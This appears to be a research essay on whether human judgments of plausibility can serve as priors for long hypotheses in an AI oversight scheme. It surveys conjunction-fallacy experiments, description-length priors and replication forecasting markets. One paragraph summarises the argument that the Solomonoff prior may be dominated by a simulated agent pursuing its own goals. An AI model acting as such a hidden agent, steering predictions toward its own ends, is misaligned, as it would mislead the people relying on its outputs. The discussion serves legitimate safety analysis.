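Comparisons help, but the statements in a hypothesis still interact. Suppose Z is an account of an epidemic in a town, and someone proposes adding the sentence "The water from the Mill Street pump was clean." Taken alone, the sentence might have a probability of 0.9, so adding it would lower the log prior by only 0.1 nats. But if, according to page 12, nearly everyone who drank from that pump fell ill, the probability might be 0.05, and adding the sentence would lower the log prior by 3 nats. The formula for adding a statement uses the probability of the new sentence given all of Z, so the person has to know about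 page 12 or have an assistant who points it out.

The interactions between statements can matter more than their individual probabilities. A thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, are almost certainly not all true. If the statements are either all true or all false, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99. These two probabilities are about ten nats apart, but a judge who considered the statements one at a time would rate each one the same in both cases. If some of the statements conflict, the probability that all of them are true could even be zero. This is the strongest part of Ngo's objection, because Barnes's replies don't explain how a person would tell these cases apart.

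Barnes didn't respond to the point about specific claims, which is also the least worrying point. The description of a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog is a specific claim about the world, and Z should contain exactly this kind of claim.

### Doubts about the question itself

Some Bayesian statisticians don't assign probabilities to whole models. Gelman (2007) uses Bayesian inference to summarize uncertainty within a model, but not to express uncertainty between models. Gelman evaluates a model by how well its predictions fit the data and prior information, which avoids having to say how probable the model was beforehand. But the photos alone wouldn't separate the two husky rules, since both fit them equally well. Only the prior information could do that, and deciding that a breed's name probably doesn't refer to snow is itself a judgment of plausibility.

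Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, raises a different difficulty: a prior is normally spread over complete hypotheses, only one of which can be true, but most hypotheses people discuss are partial. "The disease spreads through water" and "children catch it more easily" could both be true, so assigning more probability to one doesn't require assigning less to the other. Ngo thinks people can still hold a degree of belief in each and update it on evidence, but that these degrees of belief aren't a prior in the usual sense. Even a library describes only part of the world, so any realistic Z is also partial. A person who uses it to label a photo or predict an illness has to fill the gaps from their own background knowledge, and two people may fill them differently.

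Ngo also prefers to give models degrees of truth, instead of only asking how likely they are to be true. General relativity is false by a strict true-or-false standard, because it is inconsistent with quantum mechanics, but it is a much better theory than most. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* likewise argues for truth values between true and false, and for reasoning in terms of models instead of separate propositions. If this is right, judges should not be asked for the probability that every statement in Z is true, even if they could estimate it well. We would then need to specify what they should estimate instead and how to combine it with the fit to the data, since Bayes' rule does not take degrees of truth as inputs.

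### Measuring plausibility by length

The third position is that people's intuitions are too unreliable or too vague to supply a usable prior, and that a formal measure should replace or constrain them. The usual candidate is description length, the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest computer program that specifies a hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n. This is the chance of producing a particular n-bit program by tossing a coin for every bit. For a 15-bit program, the chance is one in 2^15, or about one in 33,000.

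Suppose someone records 60 flashes from a lighthouse, which follow the pattern long, short, short. One program repeats that pattern forever. Another prints a stored list of all 60 flashes. The program lengths below are invented, but the list needs at least one bit for each flash.

| | Repeat the pattern | Print the list |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 bits | 65 bits |
| Prior weight | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4 × 10^19 |
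| Fit to the 60 flashes | perfect | perfect |
| Prediction for the next flash | long | none |

The 50-bit difference makes the repeating pattern about 10^15 times as probable as the list, a gap of 35 nats. Both programs fit the data equally well, but the prior favors the repeating pattern, as most people would.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this idea in the 1960s to every possible program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the resulting prior as an attempt to give the probability of any finite string of symbols, using the set of all Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. In one common version, the probability of a string x is

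M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.) To predict the next flash, one adds up the weights of the programs that have matched all of the flashes so far and sees what share of the total goes to those that print "long" next. In the lighthouse example, nearly all of the weight would be on programs that continue the pattern.

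This gives at least a theoretical answer to Ngo's question about combining many claims. If a thousand statements about the orbits of planets all follow from the law of gravity and a few starting positions, a program needs only the law and the positions to generate them. Its length therefore reflects how the statements are related, instead of counting each one as a separate risk of error. Unlike a person's judgment, a formula's result also doesn't change with fatigue or with the wording of the question.

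A milder version would keep the human judge and use length as a check. For example, one could subtract a fixed penalty from the log prior for each added statement and ask the judge to justify any exceptions. A penalty of 0.01 nats per statement would be enough to offset the slight credulity that inflates the priors of long hypotheses. A fixed penalty would be crude, though, because statements range from near certainties to wild guesses.

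### Why a formula doesn't settle the matter

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Christiano described a language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row before a program can do anything interesting, so the 15-bit lighthouse program would take 150 bits. But a programmer could first write an interpreter for an ordinary language, then write everything else in the ordinary language. If the interpreter took 300 bits, this would save space for any program longer than 33 bits.

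So switching to the clumsy language adds at most 300 bits to any hypothesis. More generally, for any universal prior P and any prior Q that a computer can calculate, there is some positive constant c such that P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every string x. If one hypothesis fits better than another, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. However, 300 bits is 208 nats, so if the better hypothesis gains 0.01 nats per example, this could take more than 20,000 examples. If the hypotheses fit equally well, the language can decide between them no matter how much data there is. Someone who picked a language with a one-letter command for the white-pixel rule would find that rule very plausible, so the prior still depends on human judgment about which language to use.

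Description length is also impossible to calculate in general. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, one would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce it and which run forever, and no general method can determine that. An ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit, but it may be far too high. For example, it would find almost no pattern in a million digits of pi, although a short program can print them all.

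Compressing the text of a long English hypothesis does not measure the probability of its claims. "It rained on Tuesday or Wednesday" is longer than "It rained on Tuesday" but more probable. If Z already includes the claim that the pump water was clean, adding a sentence that denies it would take only a few more bits, since most of the words are the same, but would reduce Z's probability to zero. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem because its hypotheses are complete programs that generate the data, but nobody knows how to turn a theory about epidemics or history into such a program. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* notes that formal languages can express only ideas that people can define precisely, which rules out many of the words in a typical explanation.

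Even if someone could overcome all of this, it is unclear why shorter hypotheses should be true more often. Physicists have done well with short laws, but biologists' best account of a cell has grown much longer as they have learned more. *Against strong bayesianism* questions whether Solomonoff's method is an ideal version of human reasoning. To be sure of including the truth, the method has to consider every way the universe could be, which no person does. The essay compares the method to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Blockhead gives the right answers without doing anything like thinking, so it would be odd to treat it as a standard for human reasoning.

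Christiano doubts the formula for another reason, which is that a careful thinker can often do better than a prior over random programs. For example, the thinker can rule out the overwhelming majority of programs by ignoring every hypothesis in which they wouldn't exist. The shortest program that predicts real data might therefore be one that simulates an intelligent agent and uses its predictions. That agent could have its own goals, a worry Christiano also had about neural networks. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this argument. If Christiano is right, using a prior that favors short programs could mean relying on an unknown agent's judgment, which makes an assisted person's judgment look more attractive.

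Barnes's argument about deferring also applies here. People who find description length convincing can use it whenever they like and ignore it when it favors the white-pixel rule. Supporters of a formula would object that people will ignore it in the wrong cases. Which side is right depends on how people judge in practice.

### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help to answer.

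1. **Does detail distort judgment?** If people find an account more probable after someone adds details to it, their priors are wrong in a predictable direction and a penalty for length would help. If the error disappears when they see both versions side by side, Barnes's comparisons may be enough.
2. **Do people's judgments track the truth?** Ngo's claim about simple statements implies that even experts will often give high probabilities to claims that turn out false. Forecasts of results that nobody has seen yet can test this, one short claim at a time.
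3. **Do judges agree with each other?** A network can learn to imitate "the human prior" only if there is roughly one to imitate. If two qualified people read the same document and their ratings depend more on who they are than on what it contains, the choice of judge will decide which hypothesis wins.
4. **Can judgments of the parts stand in for a judgment of the whole?** Nobody can read a library in one sitting, so the first position needs an assisted person who sees a few pages at a time to reach about the same verdict as someone who has studied all of it. The hardest test would be a document in which every page is believable but two distant pages conflict.
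5. **Does the judgment survive selection?** A search that looks through thousands of candidates for the highest score will tend to find the ones that people overrate. People might be accurate about hypotheses picked at random and still be badly wrong about the winner, so a fair test has to include hypotheses that someone, or some system, has chosen because they sound plausible.

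## Whether length and detail mislead judges

Adding a statement to a hypothesis can make it easier to believe, even though it can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report the classic experiments on this error, which tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Critics reply that the participants understood the questions differently from the experimenters, or that their judgments were basically sound but noisy. Both replies have some support, but they are less reassuring for long hypotheses than they first seem.

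### Stories that seem more probable than their parts

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. The forecasters made the same kind of error about oil consumption, and 245 students made it about a flood.

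| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% | 1.2 |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops 30% | 0.36% | 0.5 |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% | 0.3 |

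The averages are geometric means. These gaps are lower limits on the inconsistency. If the forecasters believed that half of the possible breakdowns in relations involved an invasion of Poland, they should have given the combination 0.07%. One added clause would then have produced a discrepancy of nearly a factor of seven, or 1.9 nats.

Tversky and Kahneman think that adding a cause changes the question people answer. People find it hard to estimate how likely two superpowers are to break off relations, but they can easily see that an invasion might lead to a break. The probability of a break given an invasion then raises their estimate of the probability that both will happen.

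In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, the more detailed answer misleads people because it resembles the description they are given. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When 142 students chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because it includes the first. In a version with eight statements to rank, doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability did no better.

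Medical training didn't help either. The researchers asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how probable they were in a patient. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the options included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom. Nearly all of those questioned afterward said they had understood that a patient listed with one symptom could have others.

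Adding a detail makes a hypothesis seem more probable only if the detail fits with the rest. When Linda was described only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone thought she was less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. People also thought a man called Bill was less likely to be bored by music and play jazz than to do either one. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, the figure fell to 29%. So people respond to coherence more than to length, and a long hypothesis can still seem too probable if its author has worked to make it coherent.

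Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the 85% figure does not estimate how often people misjudge ordinary claims. They regard the reversals as an extreme symptom of a more general tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever seems typical or comes easily to mind.

### Whether comparing two versions helps

Barnes suggested that people could judge whether a change makes a hypothesis more or less plausible instead of rating the whole hypothesis. The Linda problem is a comparison of this kind, with a single added clause, and most people got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman tried to make the answer more obvious. When they reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, 57% of students still rated the longer one as more probable. When they asked students which statement they would rather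 bet on, 56% chose the longer one. When they presented the correct argument alongside an argument from resemblance, 65% found the latter more convincing.

Only 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated the two statements directly. Asking about numbers of people also reduced the error. In a health survey problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

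These remedies work by getting people to notice that one group contains the other. That could help a judge who sees two drafts of Z that differ by one sentence. It wouldn't help with two rival textbooks, because neither contains the other and no simple rule determines which is more probable. Judges could make the same error in favor of the more coherent textbook, and no one would be able to catch it.

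### What people take "probable" to mean

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) objected that these answers aren't errors. He points out that for frequentists, the dominant school of statisticians, probability is how often something happens in the long run. Whether Linda is a bank teller is a single case, so on this view probability theory doesn't apply to it. Gigerenzer also cites experiments by Klaus Fiedler in which 91% and 83% of participants made the error when they ranked Linda statements by probability. The figures were 22% and 17% when the question was how many women like Linda fit each statement.

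The philosophical objection can't be used to defend people's priors, because if single events have no probability, neither does a particular theory about an epidemic, and asking people for its prior makes no sense. The finding about frequencies is more useful, but it requires a group to count. People can imagine 100 women like Linda, but it is much less clear what 100 cases like a given chemistry textbook would be.

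Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested whether people take the word "probability" in a nonmathematical sense. Eighteen students in Munich did the Linda problem and then explained the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had made the conjunction error, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. When the students chose from a list of meanings, they most often chose possibility, conceivability, plausibility and reasonableness.

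Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that this is a sensible way to understand the question, because people assume the experimenter described Linda for a reason, and the description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical comparison. In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description. When they then ranked the statements by probability, 59% made the error, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the ranking. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27% and 82%.

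Tversky and Kahneman had already tried to avoid the word "probability" by asking students to bet. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. With real money at stake, 65% chose GRGRRR, although it contains another option, RGRRR, and so can't come up more often. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. On that reading, the longer sequence is about twice as probable (0.082 against 0.041).

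If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, people may be better at probability than the Linda problem suggests, but the same explanation makes it harder to justify using plausibility ratings in Bayes' rule. They cite an experiment by Macdonald and Gilhooly in which people ranked the statements about Linda by "believability" instead of "probability", and the average ranks hardly changed. People asked which of two hypotheses is more plausible may well judge which is the more credible story, and a story can become more credible as it becomes less probable.

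### An experiment designed by both sides

Ralph Hertwig also suspected that some people misread the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues, so some people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. In Munich, he had asked separate groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The averages were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

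Kahneman disagreed with this explanation, and he and Hertwig agreed to run experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001), the three asked students how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Some students saw the awkward phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig had proposed because it rules out the "either group" reading. Each student judged only one of the phrases below, though in two of the experiments they also judged other groups, such as teachers.

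Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with 1,032 Americans recruited online (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates for Linda.

| | Experiment 1: one other group | Experiment 2: no other groups | Experiment 3: five other groups | 2021 replication: no other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
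| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Experiments 1 and 3 favored Kahneman, since Hertwig's phrase made no difference. Experiment 2 favored Hertwig, which surprised Kahneman. He suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when it stands alone, but judge by resemblance when they compare it with others. Hertwig pointed out that the extra groups in Experiment 3 had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combination about the same. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to put on the page.

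The replication, which had far more participants, found the effect with both phrases even though no other groups were present. This is strong evidence against the "and" explanation and casts doubt on Kahneman's account of Experiment 2. But the replication found no effect for James, a rebellious college dropout from a Bohemian family. The average estimate was 18 for Republicans and 15 for those who were also artists. James had produced the effect only some of the time in the original experiments. So people can still make the error when asked for frequencies, though a fitting detail doesn't reliably cause it.

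Researchers still dispute what causes the conjunction fallacy. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) describe its cognitive roots as unclear. They use simple visual tasks to study it because stories like Linda's leave so much room for interpretation.

### Spelling out the possibilities

Authors can also lengthen a hypothesis by listing the ways it could be true. "The patient has an infection" and "the patient has pneumonia, a kidney infection or some other infection" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why people nevertheless give them different probabilities. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged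 probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. If "infection" and "something else" each have a support of 2, infection gets 50%. If listing particular infections raises the first figure to 3, it gets 60%, although nobody has learned anything about the patient.

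In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students' estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same pattern among doctors in 1995. Doctors considering a woman with abdominal pain gave about 50% to "none of the above" when the list named two diagnoses. When the list named three more, those three and "none of the above" together got about 69%.

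The doctors' result suggests that long hypotheses can mislead judges, because the people who write them usually describe one explanation in detail and leave its rivals as a vague "something else". A judge who has read two hundred pages about contaminated water and nothing about other routes of infection will probably assign those other routes too low a probability.

Unpacking a hypothesis into examples can also lower its judged probability. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a death was due to disease. People gave lower estimates when the question listed uncommon causes of death, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, plus "any other disease", than when it just said "disease", even though both descriptions cover the same deaths. The uncommon examples seem to have drawn attention away from heart disease and cancer, which people would otherwise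 have thought of first.

Added detail can therefore make a hypothesis seem either more or less plausible. A cause that fits the story or a list of typical cases tends to make it seem more plausible. A list of odd cases or a detail that clashes with the rest tends to make it seem less so. This weakens the case for correcting human priors with a fixed penalty for each statement. The penalty would help when people overrate a hypothesis because it includes an invasion of Poland, but it would increase the error when they underrate one because it mentions cirrhosis.

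### Noisy judgments

Another group of psychologists accepts that people's answers break the rules of probability but attributes much of this to random error. They suggest that people estimate an event's probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting those in which it happens. To judge the chance of rain, for example, someone might think of several similar days and count how many were wet.

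Random error alone can produce the conjunction error. Suppose the true probability of B is 0.30 and that of A and B together is 0.25. A judge recalls five cases to estimate the first and another five to estimate the second. Both estimates are right on average, but each depends on which cases come to mind. The binomial distribution gives the chances of each result:

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Estimate for B is higher | 43% |
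| Estimates are equal | 28% |
| Estimate for A and B is higher | 29% |

So nearly three in ten judges would rate the combination as more probable, even though none of them favors detail. Averaging the ratings of 100 such judges would put the two in the right order about 96% of the time.

People's judgments are also less extreme than they should be, which simple counting doesn't explain. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, compare two models that add an explanation for this. In the first, by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, memory is faulty, so that a judge misreads each case with probability d, taking a wet day for a dry one or the reverse. The average estimate of an event with probability P is then

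(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.99 gets an average estimate of 0.89.

The second model is called the Bayesian sampler. Here memory is accurate, but the judge makes allowance for having recalled only a few cases. Someone who draws a red ball from an urn shouldn't conclude that every ball is red. If every mix of red and blue was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the share of red balls is two thirds. A judge who recalls k cases of the event out of N gives the estimate

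(k + b) / (N + 2b)

where a larger b means a stronger pull toward 50%. With five cases and b equal to 1, the estimate can't fall below 1/7, or 0.14, even if the judge recalls no cases of the event. The average estimate follows the same formula as in Costello and Watts's model, with d equal to b/(N + 2b).

Since the two models predict the same averages, Sundh and colleagues looked at how much repeated judgments vary. Counting cases makes answers vary most for events near 50% and least for events near 0% and 100%, and people's judgments show this pattern. Faulty memory would not change how variation relates to the average, but an adjustment made after counting would. The data favored the Bayesian sampler with a small number of recalled cases.

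Costello and Watts have another piece of evidence, from a rule of probability that people apparently follow quite well on average:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If all four judgments contain the same noise, it adds d to each average. The sum adds two of these averages and subtracts the other two, so the d's cancel. In Costello and Watts's experiments, the sum was close to zero on average, even though many individual judgments broke other rules of probability. There is no obvious reason why people who judged only by resemblance would produce this result.

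Noise can also explain why 58% of students judged that a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack, while only 29% made the same error when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. Most men who have had heart attacks are fairly old, so the combination is nearly as probable as the heart attack alone, and a little noise is enough to reverse their order. The combination is much less probable when it involves two different men, so noise reverses the order less often.

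But equal noise in both judgments can't produce an error rate above 50% when people choose between two statements, so it can't explain the 85% for Linda, or even the 58%. It also can't explain why the forecasters' average was higher for the invasion of Poland with the suspension than for the suspension alone, because the formula always gives a more probable event a higher average. The models can fit these results if we assume that combinations are subject to more noise or a stronger adjustment, perhaps because people find it harder to think of examples of them. For instance, if d is 0.1 for an event with a probability of 0.05, the average estimate is 0.14, but if d is 0.2 for a combination with a probability of 0.04, the average is 0.22.

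Whether averaging many judges helps depends on the noise in their judgments. If judgments of combinations are as noisy as judgments of their parts, averaging removes the errors in ranking. If judgments of combinations are noisier, averaging makes the wrong ranking more certain. Tversky and Kahneman would also expect averaging to fail, because they doubt that people have coherent beliefs underneath their errors.

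Even in the favorable case, averages are of little use for very improbable hypotheses. Two hypotheses with priors of one in ten thousand and one in ten billion are nearly 14 nats apart, but with d at 0.1 their average estimates would be 0.10008 and 0.10000. Recovering the gap would require knowing d almost exactly and having an enormous number of judges. People might do better if they compared the two hypotheses directly, but these models describe only estimates of probability and give no reason to expect that.

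### Lovely explanations and likely ones

The experiments on conjunctions use statements of a clause or two, whereas a long hypothesis is meant to explain something. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the one most probably true, from the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory that accounts for every odd detail of an assassination would explain a great deal but is probably false.

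Lipton thought that scientists often use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He accepted that this needs a defense, since nothing guarantees that the actual world is the loveliest one. For someone rating Z, the question is whether the explanations people prefer tend to be true. Experiments have produced conflicting results even about which explanations people prefer.

Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms that one disease or two separate ones could explain, and they strongly preferred the single disease. Many chose it even when the diseases' frequencies favored the pair, and people needed stronger evidence than probability requires before they chose the pair. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, while each of the other two affects one in 20. If those two are independent, one alien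 in 400 has both, so the pair is two and a half times as probable.

In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied explanations that people had written for one another online, many of them on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Readers preferred the more complex explanations, which mentioned more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

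The two findings may be compatible. In Lombrozo's problems, either diagnosis fully accounted for the symptoms, so a second disease added nothing. Everyday explanations are rarely complete, so another mechanism can explain something the others leave out. But Zemla and colleagues asked how good the explanations were, which is closer to asking about loveliness than probability. A long Z would contain many mechanisms and leave little unexplained, so readers could find it very satisfying whether or not it was true.

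In 2020 Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo defended the use of such preferences. They argued that the qualities people value in explanations correspond to parts of Bayes' rule. For two facts, f and g, and an explanation E, the log-likelihood can be written as

log P(f, g | E) = log P(f | E) + log P(g | E) + log [P(f, g | E) / (P(f | E) × P(g | E))]

The first two terms measure how well E accounts for each fact separately. The third measures how well E ties the facts together, the quality that makes a detective's solution so satisfying. Simplicity enters through the prior. Someone who enjoys these qualities in the right proportions would be doing something close to Bayesian reasoning without any arithmetic. Caring too much about tying facts together would draw a person to conspiracy theories.

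This defense is more encouraging for judgments of which explanation is best overall than for judgments of priors, because most of these qualities belong to the likelihood. If people can't set aside how well a hypothesis explains the facts when they rate its prior, an oversight scheme that factors in the likelihood afterward will count the same evidence twice. The baker who began with odds of 1 to 9 on dead yeast should have moved to 2 to 1 after seeing a flat loaf. Counting the loaf twice gives odds of 36 to 1, a probability of 97% instead of 67%.

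### Padded text and documents of many pages

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to add words without adding content. In 2022, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues did this to referees' reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, making the reviews much longer. Authors and other reviewers then rated the quality of either an original review or a padded one. The padded reviews got higher ratings, even though the raters were researchers who read and write reviews as part of their job. Mathematical complexity can mislead experts in a similar way.

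In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a language model's answer to a question, along with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Longer explanations likewise made them more confident, but the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy in general.

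This second experiment is closer to rating plausibility, since people gave a probability that something was true. But they were judging a short answer, and they might reasonably have treated the supporting text as evidence that the model's answer was correct. In a long hypothesis, the additional text is part of what people have to judge. Each added claim is another way for the hypothesis to be wrong, so confidence should fall, whereas in Steyvers's experiment it only needed to stay the same.

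The results for single clauses also can't be scaled up to long hypotheses. Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario raised the forecasters' estimate by a factor of 3.4. If five more details had each done the same, the estimate would have exceeded 100%, so the effect of detail has to level off. But readers can greatly overestimate a long hypothesis even if added detail doesn't raise their estimate. Suppose a reader's impression of a document forms in the first few pages and stays the same for the next thousand statements, each of which has a probability of 0.99 given everything before it. The reader's estimate ends up ten nats too high because it should have fallen.

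We don't know whether readers behave like this. They might become more suspicious as the claims accumulate, or mark down the whole document after finding one false statement. The experiments on conjunctions, unpacking and alien diseases used a few sentences at most, and the padded reviews were longer but contained no new claims. Nobody appears to have given people a twenty-page account of an epidemic, added fifty believable statements to half of the copies, and checked whether the additions lowered readers' estimates by close to half a nat, as fifty statements with a probability of 0.99 each should.

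## Forecasting whether published findings will replicate

Scientists have forecast whether well over a hundred published findings would hold up in repeat studies, whose results have since shown how often the forecasts were right. Because forecasters usually see the original evidence, some of their apparent skill at judging plausibility may be skill at reading a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Most projects count a replication as successful if the result is significant and in the same direction as the original.

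### How a replication market works

Replication markets let researchers bet on whether published findings will replicate. Robin Hanson suggested the idea in his paper "Could gambling save science?", according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. Traders receive tokens that they can later exchange for money, and use them to buy contracts. One kind of contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, and the other kind does the reverse. Someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should want the first kind at any price below 0.70 tokens. The price of that contract rises as people buy it, and its final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate.

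A market on a single finding may have only a few dozen traders, so a buyer could wait days for a seller. The organizers avoid this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers both contracts at prices based on past sales. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

price = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

Here q is the number of "replicates" contracts sold so far minus the number of "fails" contracts, and b is a constant the organizers choose. The price starts at 0.50, and every b "replicates" contracts sold add one nat to its log odds.

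Suppose b is 100 and the first trader thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating. Buying 85 "replicates" contracts moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 and costs 51 tokens. The trader makes 34 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 51 if it doesn't. At a 70% chance, the average gain is about 8 tokens. Another contract would cost more than 0.70, so the trader stops. A second trader who thinks the price is now too high can lower it by buying "fails" contracts.

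People who know a lot about a finding can bet more on it, so the market price can give their opinions more weight than a plain average would. But traders who dislike risk or run out of tokens will stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate, so the price is only roughly a probability.

### Surveys and group discussion

In the simpler survey method, each person privately states a probability for each finding, and the organizers average these probabilities. In most of the market studies, traders filled in a survey before the market opened, so researchers can compare the two methods using the same people.

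The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses structured group discussion instead. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. Group members read the paper and the claim, and each privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim will replicate, with reasons. They then see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons, and privately give a second set of estimates. A formula combines these into one forecast.

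The discussion can help people notice problems they had missed, such as an odd choice of statistical test. It is also closer than a market to the assisted judgment Barnes has in mind, because people exchange arguments and not just prices.

### The first 103 findings

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts from four projects, with 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. A forecast counted as correct if it was at least 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't.

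| Findings from | Number | Replicated | Average market price | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Two economics journals | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

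Market prices and survey averages both predicted the outcomes, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.56. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. That gap could easily be chance, but the markets also had a smaller average error, partly because survey averages stayed closer to 50%. The results were much less impressive for economics, where the forecasts were right 61% of the time, no better than predicting success every time.

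Forecasters were also too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore much more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 3 replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed to replicate.

In these counts, a price below 50% was nearly nine times as common among findings that failed to replicate as among those that replicated, so it provides 2.2 nats of evidence against a finding. A price of 50% or more was only twice as common among findings that replicated as among those that failed, so it provides 0.7 nats in favor. If judgments of hypotheses follow the same pattern, a judge's rejection is stronger evidence than a judge's approval.

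Gordon and colleagues point out that some replications may have missed real effects. The samples in the first two projects were large enough to detect an effect of the originally reported size about 90% of the time, but published effects are often exaggerated, and a smaller effect would be easier to miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because Many Labs 2 had much larger samples and its average price was still 18 points too high, although it also set a stricter standard for success.

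Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, looked more closely at the markets for the psychology journals. An extra percentage point on the price went with about one extra point on the replication rate, but the rate was roughly 17 points below the price throughout. (With only 41 completed replications, even a gap that large could be chance.)

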